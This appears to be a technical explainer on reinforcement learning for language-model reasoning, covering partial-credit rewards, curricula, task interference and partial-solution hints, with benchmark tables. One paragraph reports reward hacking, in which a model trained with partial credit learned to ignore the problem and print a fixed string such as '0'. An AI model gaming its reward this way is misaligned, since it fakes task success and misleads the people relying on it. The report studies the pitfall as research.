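
| Test problems | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, basic difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, easy | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, medium | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard | below 10% |
| New combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | near zero |

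"Easy" is one level above "basic" on this scale. Before training, the model had almost never solved the new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity added. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs make this kind of transfer easier because the model can join pieces of code it has learned separately. Periodic motion requires a new idea about the problem, which training did not provide.

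### When more passed tests lead nowhere

The warm-up failed on a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, in which the program must put a given string at the front of the tape. Partial credit rose modestly and levelled off, and no program passed every test. Since painters add colours only at the end, one solution is to add a marker and the new string there, then move the original colours one at a time from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front. A program that does only half of this leaves the tape in the wrong order, so it probably passes few more tests than one that does none of it.

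Partial credit can also reward programs that don't try to solve the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment in which a program received 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed a wrong answer, and 1 if it passed every test. The model learned to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and it solved fewer problems than a model trained without partial credit. Suppose a real attempt is fully correct 5% of the time, crashes 50% of the time, and prints a wrong answer the other 45%. Its average reward is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 a program reliably receives for printing "0".

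*CoRPO* (2025) points out a further problem with GRPO, which gives a failed rollout a positive advantage whenever it scores above its group's average. Suppose 15 of 16 programs pass two tests out of ten and the other passes three. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the program that passes three has an advantage of about +3.9, the same as a single fully correct program would have among 15 complete failures.

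*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested partial credit on ordinary programming problems, using three models and two training algorithms in four combinations. In all four, rewarding the share of tests passed, rather than only programs that passed every test, lowered pass@16 by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The effect on pass@1 ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.3. In the main comparison, the two rewards led to the same outcome on 97% of the 3,521 training problems, with 2,650 solved under both and 774 under neither. The other 97 were split almost evenly between the two rewards, so partial credit did not make a new set of problems solvable.

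One study examined 392 problems for which a group of 16 programs contained no complete solution. For each problem, it made one small update using partial credit and measured whether a known correct program became more probable. On average, that program's probability hardly changed. Adding a rewritten version of the correct program to the group clearly increased the probability. The study tracked only one correct program per problem, so it could have missed progress towards a different solution.

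Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that needed only small repairs and those built on an unhelpful approach. In 225 of the 392 groups, partial credit gave a positive advantage to at least one program with an unhelpful approach and a negative advantage to a repairable one. In one problem, the program had to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it run out of time. A program closer to the correct method passed fewer tests because of a logical error, so training made it less probable.

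Weighting tests differently might reduce such errors, and *Beyond Binary* (2026) proposes weighting each test by its difficulty. But when Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight, pass@16 was 55.3%, compared with 57.6% for all-or-nothing reward. They also tried a warm-up like the one in Manufactoria, with partial credit during the first 256 of 768 training steps. Pass@16 was then 57.8%, practically the same as without the warm-up.

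The two warm-up experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Every HAS problem has the same kind of solution with a different string, so one success can help with all 742 training problems. Ordinary programming problems need many different algorithms, so solving one may help little with another. Li and colleagues' models could also solve many of their problems from the start, so they had enough successes to learn from with all-or-nothing reward. Neither experiment covers a large set of unrelated problems that all start with a zero success rate.

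## Does training on easier problems carry over to hard ones?

In the Manufactoria experiments, training on easier puzzles helped a model master a task it had never solved, provided the puzzles required the same kind of reasoning as the task. Adding easier problems is perhaps the simplest remedy for groups in which every answer is wrong, since it changes only the training data. If the model sometimes solves the easier problems, GRPO has groups with both right and wrong answers from the start, and what the model learns from them may raise its success rate on the hard problems.

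Two studies found opposite effects from adding easier problems to the training set. Prakash and Buvanesh's model failed completely on their star graphs, but succeeded once they added easier graphs. Qu and colleagues added easier mathematics problems to a hard set, and their model learned less on the hard problems than it did without the easier ones.

### Smaller graphs

A model trained only on graphs with ten branches of length ten never earned a reward. Prakash and Buvanesh then added an equal number of graphs with five branches of length five, without changing the algorithm, and the model learned to solve about 85% of the ten-by-ten graphs.

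Adding easier graphs did not always help. When the added graphs had only two branches, the model often explored two branches of a large graph and then committed to an answer. When the added graphs had paths of length two, the model could find their answers directly in the list of connections, and it showed no sign of backtracking on larger graphs. In both runs, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

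The model's habit of exploring two branches only partly explains the failure. If it had traced two of the ten branches correctly, it would have found the target a fifth of the time, often enough for ordinary training to improve the model. So it probably also failed to trace ten-node branches reliably.

It is hard to know in advance which easier examples will help, so Prakash and Buvanesh also tried mixing all four kinds of graph in equal parts. The training reward rose to 1.0, and the model began to solve unseen ten-by-ten graphs. They advise including every available level of difficulty.

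Prakash and Buvanesh explain the result in terms of skills, meaning sequences of actions that the model learns to carry out together. One skill is following a branch to its end without inventing connections and then going back to the centre. Another is working through the branches one by one. A model with these skills searches over a few choices between skills instead of a vast number of possible token sequences, so a correct rollout becomes much more likely. This is their interpretation, which they did not test separately.

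Such transfer can produce a first success on the ten-step problem. The model solves a five-step version once in 412 tries, so about one in 52 groups of eight contains both correct and incorrect answers, compared with one in 21,000 for the full problem. Suppose training raises success on the five-step version to 90%. If the full problem consists of ten steps of the same kind, the model will solve it 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time, even if it has never trained on a correct ten-step rollout.

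Similarly, a model trained only on five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. At that rate, 88% of groups of five answers contain both correct and incorrect ones, so the model has plenty to learn from in ordinary training.

### Easier mathematics problems

Qu and colleagues mixed POPE's 256 hard problems with 256 easy ones, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 30% of the time. They also used a larger mixture with about 1,000 easy problems. The table also shows how many rollouts each hard problem would receive if the trainer drew evenly from the whole mixture.

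| Training problems | Rollouts per hard problem | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% |
| 256 hard | 1,000 | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 500 | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | about 200 | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% |

The easy problems made the model better at AIME, whose questions are closer to them in difficulty, but worse at the hard set. Both mixtures still left the model better at the hard set than before training.

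On the hard set, the largest mixture's pass@1 is about a quarter of the smaller mixture's, but its pass@16 is slightly higher. A model with a pass@1 of 2.24% can reach a pass@16 of 25.12% only if its success rate is above zero on at least about 45% of the problems. The model apparently solved many of the hard problems occasionally but few reliably.

Adding the 256 easy problems sped up progress on the hard set early in training, but pass@32 then levelled off, and the run on hard problems alone kept improving and overtook the mixed run. Qu and colleagues also tried 256 even easier problems, with a base success rate of about 60%, and the model then solved even fewer of the hard ones.

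*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports results in the same direction for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On problems the base model could not solve, training only on hard examples led to a higher pass@128 than training on the full dataset, although it raised training accuracy much more slowly. Gradients were larger on the easier problems, as the factor of p in ∇p = p ∇ log p would predict.

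### How one problem can slow another

Qu and colleagues attribute the plateau to *interference*, in which progress on some problems slows or reverses progress on others because both depend on the same parameters. The idea comes from *Ray Interference* (2019), in which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues studied it in small reinforcement learning problems.

They measure interference between two tasks, A and B, by the cosine of the angle between the gradients of their success rates:

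ρ = (∇p_A · ∇p_B) / (|∇p_A| |∇p_B|)

A small update that raises success on one task raises success on the other if ρ is positive and lowers it if ρ is negative.

The smallest example has two prompts, A and B, and two possible answers. Answer 1 is correct for A and answer 2 is correct for B. The policy has a separate weight for each prompt and one shared weight that makes answer 1 more likely on both prompts. Training on A raises the shared weight, which makes the correct answer to B less likely. In this example ρ is always −1/2.

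Suppose the trainer follows the exact gradient of p_A + p_B in very small steps. Writing u for p(1 − p), Schaul and colleagues show that

rate of change of p_B = 2u_B² − u_A u_B

The first term is the gain from learning B, and the second is the damage from learning A. When p_B is small, u_B² is far smaller than u_B, so the damage outweighs the gain unless u_A is small too. Success on B falls whenever u_A is more than twice u_B.

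If p_A starts at 30% and p_B at 1%, then u_A is 0.21 and u_B is 0.0099, so p_B falls from the start. The equations predict that it drops to about 0.03% before it begins to recover, and by then the model answers A correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Reaching 50% on B takes roughly 65 times as long as training on B alone, compared with only twice as long if both prompts had started at 1%. The slowdown comes mainly from A's head start, which easy problems also have when they are mixed with hard ones.

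The long plateau occurs only when the tasks interfere and a low success rate slows learning. This pattern of interference vanished when Schaul and colleagues removed the shared weight. It also vanished when they gave the model the right answers instead of having it sample them, because the gradient then no longer contains the factor of p. In larger examples with eight prompts, the model tended to learn the last few one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

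A language model has billions of parameters, so different problems need not compete for a single shared weight, and ρ can be positive. Direct measurements still show some conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports conflicting gradients between mathematics and chat when training Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on mixtures of the two did worse in each domain than the best specialist. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), which describes training on one problem at a time, retraining Qwen3-VL-8B on a problem from an earlier stage raised success on that problem but lowered the average test score from 80.16 to 78.47. Neither result compares easy and hard problems of the same type.

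### One hard problem and one easy one

Qu and colleagues tested directly for interference by training on only two problems, one hard and one easy. In one run, the easy problem was closely related to the hard one, as judged by the similarity of the model's embeddings (numerical representations) of their texts. In another, it was the least similar easy problem. The base model solved the two easy problems at similar rates.

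In every run, the model quickly mastered the easy problem. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, progress on the hard problem stalled, and the model took much longer to solve it than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

The paper is less consistent about the effect of the related problem. The main text says that adding it slightly sped up learning, but a figure caption says that the model needed many more training steps than with the hard problem alone. Both could be true if the related problem made each rollout on the hard problem more useful but took up half of the rollouts.

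The study's best evidence for interference is the comparison between the related and unrelated easy problems. They were about equally difficult and took up the same share of training, so neither factor explains why only one of them held the model back so much. But the experiment covers a single hard problem, and the timing of the first success depends on chance. Qu and colleagues also infer the interference from learning curves rather than measuring the angle between the gradients.

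### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference between star graphs and olympiad problems is that all star graphs have the same kind of solution, so a model that can trace and backtrack on a small graph already has most of the skills it needs for a large one. One olympiad problem may need an inequality and another a construction, and an easier problem may involve neither.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) examines training on multiplication problems with different numbers of digits, mixed without a schedule. When the lengths increased gradually, the model learned the short problems first, which helped it learn the longer ones. When the gaps between lengths were large, the model made no progress on the harder problems for long periods, and some never improved. Hard problems may therefore be out of reach even when they use the same procedure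 as easier ones, if the jump in difficulty is too large. POPE's training mixture also has a gap, between problems that the model solves 30% of the time and problems it had failed 128 times.

*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) measures transfer in the other direction, from the hardest level to easier ones. Transfer was strong in Sudoku, where every puzzle follows the same rules, and much weaker in iGSM, a set of synthetic arithmetic word problems, and KodCode, a set of programming tasks.

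Learning to solve some hard mathematics problems may do little to help a model solve others. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that training raised the success rate on 60 hard problems from 10% to 28% once the model had sampled correct answers to them. The success rate did not improve on another 293 hard problems that training did not revisit, or on a held-out set. The paper notes that the model rarely solves these problems, so the experiment could have missed transfer to problems of moderate difficulty.

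The two studies also had different baselines. Plain training on the ten-by-ten graphs scored zero, so adding easier graphs could not lower the score. Plain training on POPE's hard set reached 13.55%, a score that adding easy problems could lower. In both studies, models trained on the mixtures did better on the hard task than the untrained model.

The published POPE results include no model trained only on the easy problems, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from those problems. The star-graph experiments did include such a model. It was trained only on five-by-five graphs and solved most of the ten-by-ten ones, which is clear evidence of transfer.

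Another possible explanation is that the hard problems got fewer attempts. The POPE appendix gives one set of reinforcement learning settings and mentions no adjustment for larger mixtures. If the trainer drew problems evenly, adding 256 easy problems halved the number of rollouts and updates for each hard problem, and adding 1,000 cut it to about a fifth.

The losses roughly match those shares. Training on hard problems alone raised pass@1 by 13.0 points over the base model. The smaller mixture gave 59% of that gain with half the rollouts, and the larger one gave 13% with a fifth of them. These scores alone are not enough to tell whether the losses came from interference or from too few attempts.

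Other results in the study are harder to explain by a shortage of attempts. Fewer rollouts should slow learning from the start, but the mixture was ahead early and then levelled off. The even easier problems took up the same share of training as the easy ones but did more harm. In the two-problem experiment, the unrelated problem also did more harm than the related one.

So interference probably explains some of the loss, but the study doesn't show how much. A fairer test would keep 1,000 rollouts per hard problem in every run, which would take about twice as many steps for the smaller mixture and five times as many for the larger one.

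The evidence favours adding easier problems when they use the same procedure as the hard ones and difficulty increases in small steps. When the problems are unrelated, it supports reserving a share of the rollouts for the hard ones, so that adding more easy problems doesn't take those rollouts away.

### Curricula that follow the model

A fixed mixture keeps the same proportions throughout training, even though the model's abilities change. A *curriculum* changes the problems over time. Adaptive curricula choose problems based on the model's recent results, usually favouring those it solves about half the time.

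*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu et al., 2025) divides the training set into categories, such as difficulty levels, and keeps a running score Q for each. At every step, the trainer samples categories with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where a lower τ favours high scores more strongly. It then trains on problems from those categories and moves each category's Q towards the average absolute value of the advantages its problems produced.

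With marks of 0 and 1, a correct rollout's advantage is √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one's is −√(p/(1 − p)), so the average size is

p √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

The formula gives 1 at p = 0.5, 0.6 at p = 0.1 and 0 at p = 0. It assumes that the trainer knows p, and the values for hard problems are lower when p is estimated from a real group of samples. At p = 0.01, the formula gives 0.20, but a group of eight samples usually contains no success, so the average across groups is only about 0.05.

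Favouring problems of medium difficulty is a sensible way to learn quickly. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, problems the model had solved one to six times out of eight gained 16 to 18 percentage points in success rate by the next time they came up in training. Problems it had solved less or more often gained only two to five points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it works out who owns what from a list of clues, and in ARC-1D, it infers a rule from examples. They trained the models on the three easiest levels of each puzzle and kept the hardest level for testing.

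| Hardest level, accuracy | Random order | Easy to hard | Self-Evolving Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B model | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% |
| Zebra, 3B model | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| ARC-1D, 3B model | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% |
| Countdown, 7B model | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra, 7B model | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D, 7B model | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |

The adaptive curriculum clearly helped the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one on two of the three puzzles. Each level has 200 test problems, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. The fixed easy-to-hard order did badly on Countdown, possibly because the model spent too long on problems it had already mastered.

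These scores show that skills learned on easier puzzles carried over to harder ones. They don't show that the curriculum can start learning on problems with no successes, because the models never trained on the hardest level. When every rollout in a category is marked 0, the category's Q stays at zero. The trainer still draws it occasionally. With τ at 0.25 and three categories scoring 0.8, 0.6 and 0, it would choose the last one 2.7% of the time. It will choose the category more often only after the success rate there has risen for some other reason.

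*Ladders of Thought* (2026) describes a similar scheduler that rewards a difficulty level when its validation accuracy rises above its recent average. A level stuck at zero accuracy gets no reward under that rule either. Schaul and colleagues warned in 2019 that choosing tasks by recent progress would make one task more likely to dominate the others, because tasks that are already improving get even more training.

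Adaptive curricula can therefore reach zero-success problems only through transfer from easier ones. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a schedule that explicitly relies on this transfer. The base model completes about 2% of the episodes in three groups of simulated robot tasks, 0.4% in a group of longer tasks, and almost none on most tasks from another benchmark. Training starts with the first three groups and adds harder tasks once the model begins to succeed on them without having trained on them.

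### Longer attempts for harder problems

*e3* (2025) describes a curriculum that raises the token limit along with the difficulty, to teach a model to try an approach, check it and try again within one response. If each try has a 5% chance of being right and the model can recognize a correct result, ten tries succeed 40% of the time. Retrying and checking are useful on many unrelated problems, so they could transfer in mathematics even when specific solutions do not.

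The paper compares training on easy problems alone with training on an equal mixture of easy, medium and hard ones, both with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The model trained only on easy problems did better on AIME 2025 when allowed 32,000 tokens at test time, even though AIME is closer in difficulty to the hard problems. The paper suggests that hard problems often need more than 8,000 tokens, so training on them under that limit discourages the long attempts that would eventually succeed.

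The full recipe trains on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with a limit of 16,000. Its rule of thumb is to use the smallest limit at which doubling the tokens would raise performance by no more than 20%. Starting from Qwen3-1.7B, the recipe raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8%, but pass@32 only from 65.2% to 67.2%. On HMMT 2025, pass@1 rose from 22.2% to 24.7% and pass@32 from 54.9% to 56.1%. The model became more reliable, but there is less evidence that it could solve many new problems. These are again benchmark averages, with no separate count of problems the base model never solved.

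### Making easier versions

When a dataset has no suitable easier problems, a program can sometimes generate them, as AlphaProof does with variants of a theorem it cannot prove. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) tests generated difficulty levels with a conventional reinforcement learning agent rather than a language model. Training on any one of the six levels alone, including the hardest, gave a success rate of 0%. Training on all six in order of difficulty gave 100%, as did starting at level two, three or four, but starting at level five gave 0%.

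As with the star graphs, the starting level had to be easy enough for learning to begin, and the later levels had to build on it. With a puzzle generator, researchers can create such levels by changing a few settings. Finding an easier problem that uses the idea the model is missing is much more difficult for an olympiad problem, so Qu and colleagues instead make the original problem easier by putting part of its solution in the prompt.

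## How do partial-solution hints produce a first success?

A *hint* is extra text that the trainer adds to the prompt to make a problem easier. The simplest kind is a *prefix*, the opening part of a correct solution, which the model must finish. The verifier still checks only the final answer. If the prefix helps enough, some rollouts in a group succeed while others fail, and GRPO can use the difference to train the model.

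### Starting near the end

In the ten-step problem, the model has a 0.3 chance of getting each step right, so its success rate from scratch is about six in a million. With the first eight steps in the prompt, it has to write only two, and its success rate rises to 0.3², or 9%. A group of eight rollouts then contains at least one success about half the time.

| Steps revealed | Success rate p | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
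|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 8 | 9% | 53% |
| 9 | 30% | 94% |

Training with eight steps revealed teaches the model only the last two. If it learns to get each of those right 90% of the time, its success rate on the original problem rises to 0.3^8 × 0.81, or about one in 19,000. That is nine times the original rate but still far too low for ordinary training. The trainer then has to reveal fewer steps so that the model can learn the earlier ones.

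Suppose the trainer first reveals nine steps and trains the model until it gets step ten right 90% of the time. The trainer then reveals only eight. The model has a 0.3 chance of getting step nine right and a 0.9 chance of getting step ten right after that, so p is 27%, and nearly all groups are mixed. The trainer repeats this, revealing one fewer step each time. Even at the last stage, with nothing revealed, p is 0.3 × 0.9^9, or about 12%.

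Getting a first success at each of the ten stages takes about 56 attempts in total, compared with 169,000 from scratch. For a twenty-step problem, the figures are about 220 and 29 billion. The model needs many more than one success per stage to learn anything, but the number of stages grows only in proportion to the length of the solution, while the number of attempts needed from scratch grows exponentially.

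Researchers used this idea in robotics and video games before they applied it to language models. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa and colleagues started simulated robots close to the goal and moved the starting positions further away as the robots improved. Salimans and Chen's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) used one recording of a person playing a difficult Atari game. Their program started near the end of the recording, and they moved the starting point back as it learned. According to Beliaev, a 2024 method called R3 does the same with a language model, using a worked solution in place of the recording.

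### The POPE recipe

POPE keeps each problem's prefix at one length throughout training. Qu and colleagues cut a human-written solution to each hard problem at several evenly spaced points. The base model tries to finish the problem from each point, and they keep the shortest prefix from which it succeeds at least once. If it never succeeds, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They prefer short prefixes because a long one would contain much of the reasoning the model needs to learn.

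The prompt includes an instruction to study the partial solution, work out which steps it contains and continue from where it stops. Without this instruction, a model might ignore the partial solution, since it would rarely write anything similar by itself.

The training set contains each hard problem twice, once with the prefix and instruction and once without. Everything else is ordinary GRPO. For a guided prompt, the update is

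A_1 ∇ log π(y_1 | x, z, I) + … + A_G ∇ log π(y_G | x, z, I)

where x is the problem, z the prefix, I the instruction and y_i the text that the model wrote. The prefix appears only as a condition, to the right of the bar, so the update never makes the prefix itself more probable. The model learns from its own continuations and does not imitate the human solution, unlike in methods that train directly on expert text.

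The table compares POPE with plain training on the same problems. All scores are for unguided attempts at the 256 hard problems, with up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt.

| Training problems | pass@1, plain | pass@1, POPE | pass@16, plain | pass@16, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 15.50% | 32.89% | 42.53% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 14.32% | 23.81% | 38.93% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 13.98% | 25.12% | 36.42% |

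When the model trains only on hard problems, POPE adds two points to pass@1 but nearly ten to pass@16, which means about 25 more of the 256 problems are solved within 16 tries. POPE therefore helps more by letting the model solve additional problems at least occasionally than by making it solve them reliably.

POPE improves pass@1 much more when the training set also contains easy problems. Adding 1,000 of them cut the pass@1 of plain training to 2.24%, while POPE lost 1.5 percentage points. However, POPE lists each hard problem twice, so hard problems make up about a third of its largest mixture instead of a fifth. If the trainer drew prompts evenly for 1,000 steps, each hard problem would get about 340 rollouts with POPE, half of them guided, compared with about 200 in plain training.

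The extra rollouts are unlikely to explain the gain. Plain training on equal numbers of hard and easy problems gave each hard problem about 500 rollouts but reached only 8.22%. In the two-problem experiment described earlier, the model also learned the hard problem faster when a guided copy was added than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

The gains extended to competition problems outside the training set, mainly the harder ones. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, POPE raised pass@16 on HMMT 2025 from 60.07% to 70.38%. On the easier AIME 2025, pass@1 barely changed, at 62.01% compared with 61.88%.

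In the ten-step calculation, a fixed prefix would leave the opening steps almost as hard as before. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models avoid this problem because they often revisit earlier steps, and so also practise parts of the solution that the prefix supplied.

### Choosing how much to reveal

Other methods change the length of the prefix during training. As the model improves, a prefix that once gave it an occasional success may start to produce all-correct groups.

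GHPO, a method by Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *GHPO*, gives help only after a failure. The model first attempts each problem eight times without a hint. If all eight attempts fail, the trainer changes the prompt from q to q*:

q* = q + ωh

Here h is the full reference solution and ω is the share of it that the model sees. The share starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.5 and then 0.75 in later stages if the model keeps failing. GHPO gives no hints during the first 20 training steps, because many early answers fail only for being in the wrong format.

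The method doesn't require sorting problems by difficulty in advance, but it also treats some problems that are not very hard as difficult. For example, one problem the paper presents as difficult asks how many integer lengths the third side of a triangle can have if the other two are 5 and 7.

Liu, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,300 competition problems and averaged its scores on six benchmarks, all without hints.

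| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.9% |
| GRPO, medium problems first, then harder ones | 41.5% |
| The same, with half the solution shown for hard problems | 42.2% |
| GHPO | 44.2% |

Over half of GHPO's two-point lead over the fixed hint comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the two largest mathematics benchmarks, the two methods are within 0.2 points of each other. GHPO also averaged 44.2% when trained on a smaller set without the hardest problems, so adding those problems did not raise its average. About 60% of the problems in each batch still needed hints late in training.

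AdaBack, the method in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), uses a randomized binary search to set how much of the solution to reveal, separately for each problem. The search moves towards revealing less if the model earns a high reward with a given share of the solution, and towards revealing more if the reward is low. The model can thus progress from completing the last step to writing the whole solution. The paper contrasts this with R3, which it describes as cutting solutions at every space between words and training equally on all the resulting fragments, including those that are already too easy or still too hard.

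AdaBack often matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the latter started from a model already trained on full solutions. The tests included a variant of the GSM8K school word problems that requires longer reasoning. Qu and colleagues point out that this line of work mostly covers models that write short answers to problems that aren't too hard. They say POPE does not need to adjust the hint length for models that write long reasoning.

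### A controller for the success rate

Beliaev disagrees that a fixed length is enough. His method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, adjusts the prefixes throughout training to hold the average success rate near 50%, where mixed groups are most common. Every ten training steps, it measures the recent success rate s and updates the revealed share ρ:

ρ_next = ρ + (τ − s) × (ρ − ρ_prev) / (s − s_prev)

The target τ is 0.5, and ρ_prev and s_prev are the values from the previous update. The fraction estimates how much more of the solution the model needs for each additional point of success. Suppose raising ρ from 0.60 to 0.62 increased the success rate from 40% to 44%. Gaining the six points left to reach 50% should then require 0.03 more, so the next value is 0.65. The method limits each change to 0.05 and uses binary search when the two success rates are too close for a reliable estimate.

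An average success rate of 50% can hide large differences between problems. If the model solves half of them 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, the average is still 50%, but only 57% of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers. Beliaev therefore tests every problem before training and gives harder ones up to 0.15 more of the solution and easier ones up to 0.15 less. In the last fifth of training, an upper limit on prefix length falls to zero, so the model finishes training without hints.

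He trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard problems from the DeepMath collection and tested it on 1,000 others of the same difficulty. All the methods in the table used the same amount of training compute, and the model received no prefix during the test.

| Training method | pass@1 on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| GRPO with groups of 16 | 31.7% |
| Fixed prefixes for each problem | 36.2% |
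| One prefix length for all problems, shrinking on a schedule | 36.8% |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% |

AdaPrefix-GRPO also raised pass@16 to 56.3%, compared with 35.1% for GRPO. Part of its advantage is speed, because a model that starts partway through a solution writes less. AdaPrefix-GRPO therefore made about two passes through the problems while GRPO made one. However, GRPO stayed far behind even when Beliaev trained it for as many steps, which took about twice the compute.

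The compute budget leaves out the tests that set the initial prefix lengths. These tests take about 37,000 rollouts, around two thirds as many as the whole GRPO run. But they require no parameter updates, which the paper counts as three quarters of the compute for each training token. The omitted work is therefore at most about a sixth of the GRPO budget, too little to explain the gap.

Adjusting the prefixes seems to matter more than the exact target success rate. Targets of 12.5% and 87.5% gave scores of 41.9% and 43.8%, both well above the score for fixed prefixes. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% all came within two points of the best result.

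The controlled prefixes also helped with problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, the model solved about 17% of these on a single unguided attempt and 22% within 16 attempts. There is no matching figure for GRPO, but it probably solved some of them too, since 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. Beliaev has not released the training code or the detailed logs, so these unusually large gains are hard to check. He also did not test POPE, so the disagreement over fixed prefixes remains open.

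*QuestA* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the general approach. It assumes that training makes no progress unless the model can produce at least one correct answer with more than some minimum probability. It then proves that the model can reach a high success rate in training if each question comes with a suitable partial solution. The proof covers questions with the partial solution included, so it doesn't show how well the model does on the original questions.

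### Two ways that guided training can fail

Guided and unguided rollouts of the same problem should not share a group. Suppose a group has four guided attempts, three of them correct, and four unguided attempts that all fail. The average mark is 0.375, so without division by the standard deviation, each guided success gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. The unguided attempts lose probability only because guided attempts at an easier version of the problem did better, whereas in a group of their own they would have had no effect.

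*ADHint* (2025) reports that many earlier methods combine the two kinds of rollout in this way. The guided rollouts then dominate the advantages, and the model learns to copy the style of the hints. Hints from other reasoning models are often much longer than the model's own answers, which makes the imbalance worse. *HINT* (2025) also attributes failures of guided training to a large mismatch between the outside text and what the model would write.

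Shortening hints on a fixed schedule can also make training unstable. A version of *ADHint* that did this became unstable late in training, and its entropy rose sharply. The full method instead sets each hint's length by the problem's difficulty. Beliaev also shortens prefixes on a schedule, but only in the last fifth of training, when the model has already learned to manage with shorter prefixes. The shortening raised the score from 44.8% to 48.2%.

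### When a longer hint doesn't help

All these rules for choosing hint length assume that revealing more of a solution makes the problem easier. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found many exceptions. They divided the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking into episodes, each ending where the model stops to check or reconsider its work. They then gave the first k episodes to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a related model that writes shorter answers, and recorded whether it solved the problem.

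For 68% to 75% of problems, success did not increase steadily as the model received more episodes. For example, it could solve a problem after five episodes and fail after six. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few key episodes matter much more than the total length, and that extra episodes can distract the model. On average, the model needed 27.5% of the episodes and 11.9% of the tokens to succeed. Of the problems that needed a hint, 90% required no more than the first 25 episodes.

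When Beliaev compared neighbouring prefix lengths, the longer one did worse only about 6% of the time. This figure measures something different from the earlier one, because it is a share of comparisons rather than problems. He compared five lengths, which gives four comparisons per problem. If each has a 6% chance of showing a decline, about 22% of problems will show at least one.

Fan and colleagues tested many more lengths, and they counted a problem as an exception if the model failed even once after a success. If the model made one attempt at each of 20 lengths and always had a 95% chance of succeeding, it would fail at least once on 64% of problems. Chance may therefore account for many of the exceptions. The hints also differ, because a model's raw reasoning contains wrong turns that a finished solution leaves out.

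*KnowRL* (2026) reports a related pattern in which performance jumps when the hint includes a critical piece of knowledge. A variation on the ten-step problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has a 0.9 chance of getting each of nine steps right but only a 0.0001 chance of finding the sixth. Revealing the first five steps raises p from about 4 to 7 in 100,000, which makes no practical difference. Revealing the sixth as well raises p to 66%.

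In this case, moving the starting point back works until the model has to write the sixth step itself, and then p falls below 0.0001 again. Starting near the end means the model doesn't have to get many uncertain steps right at once, but it doesn't make any single step easier to find. Qu and colleagues accept that some problems require knowledge the model lacks, and suggest that the model may need to train on the solution text itself for these problems.

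The point where a prefix ends can therefore matter as much as its length. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reveals 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the solution, measured in characters and cut between words. A cut at 40% could fall just before or just after the key idea. In Beliaev's tests, cutting prefixes at the end of a sentence gave 48.2% and cutting at an exact token gave 46.8%, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

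### Plans and general advice

A hint can also describe the key idea without giving the opening of the solution. In SAGE, the method of Liao and colleagues, the model being trained writes its own hints. It reads the reference solution and writes a short plan at one of three levels of detail. The same model then attempts the problem with this plan in the prompt.

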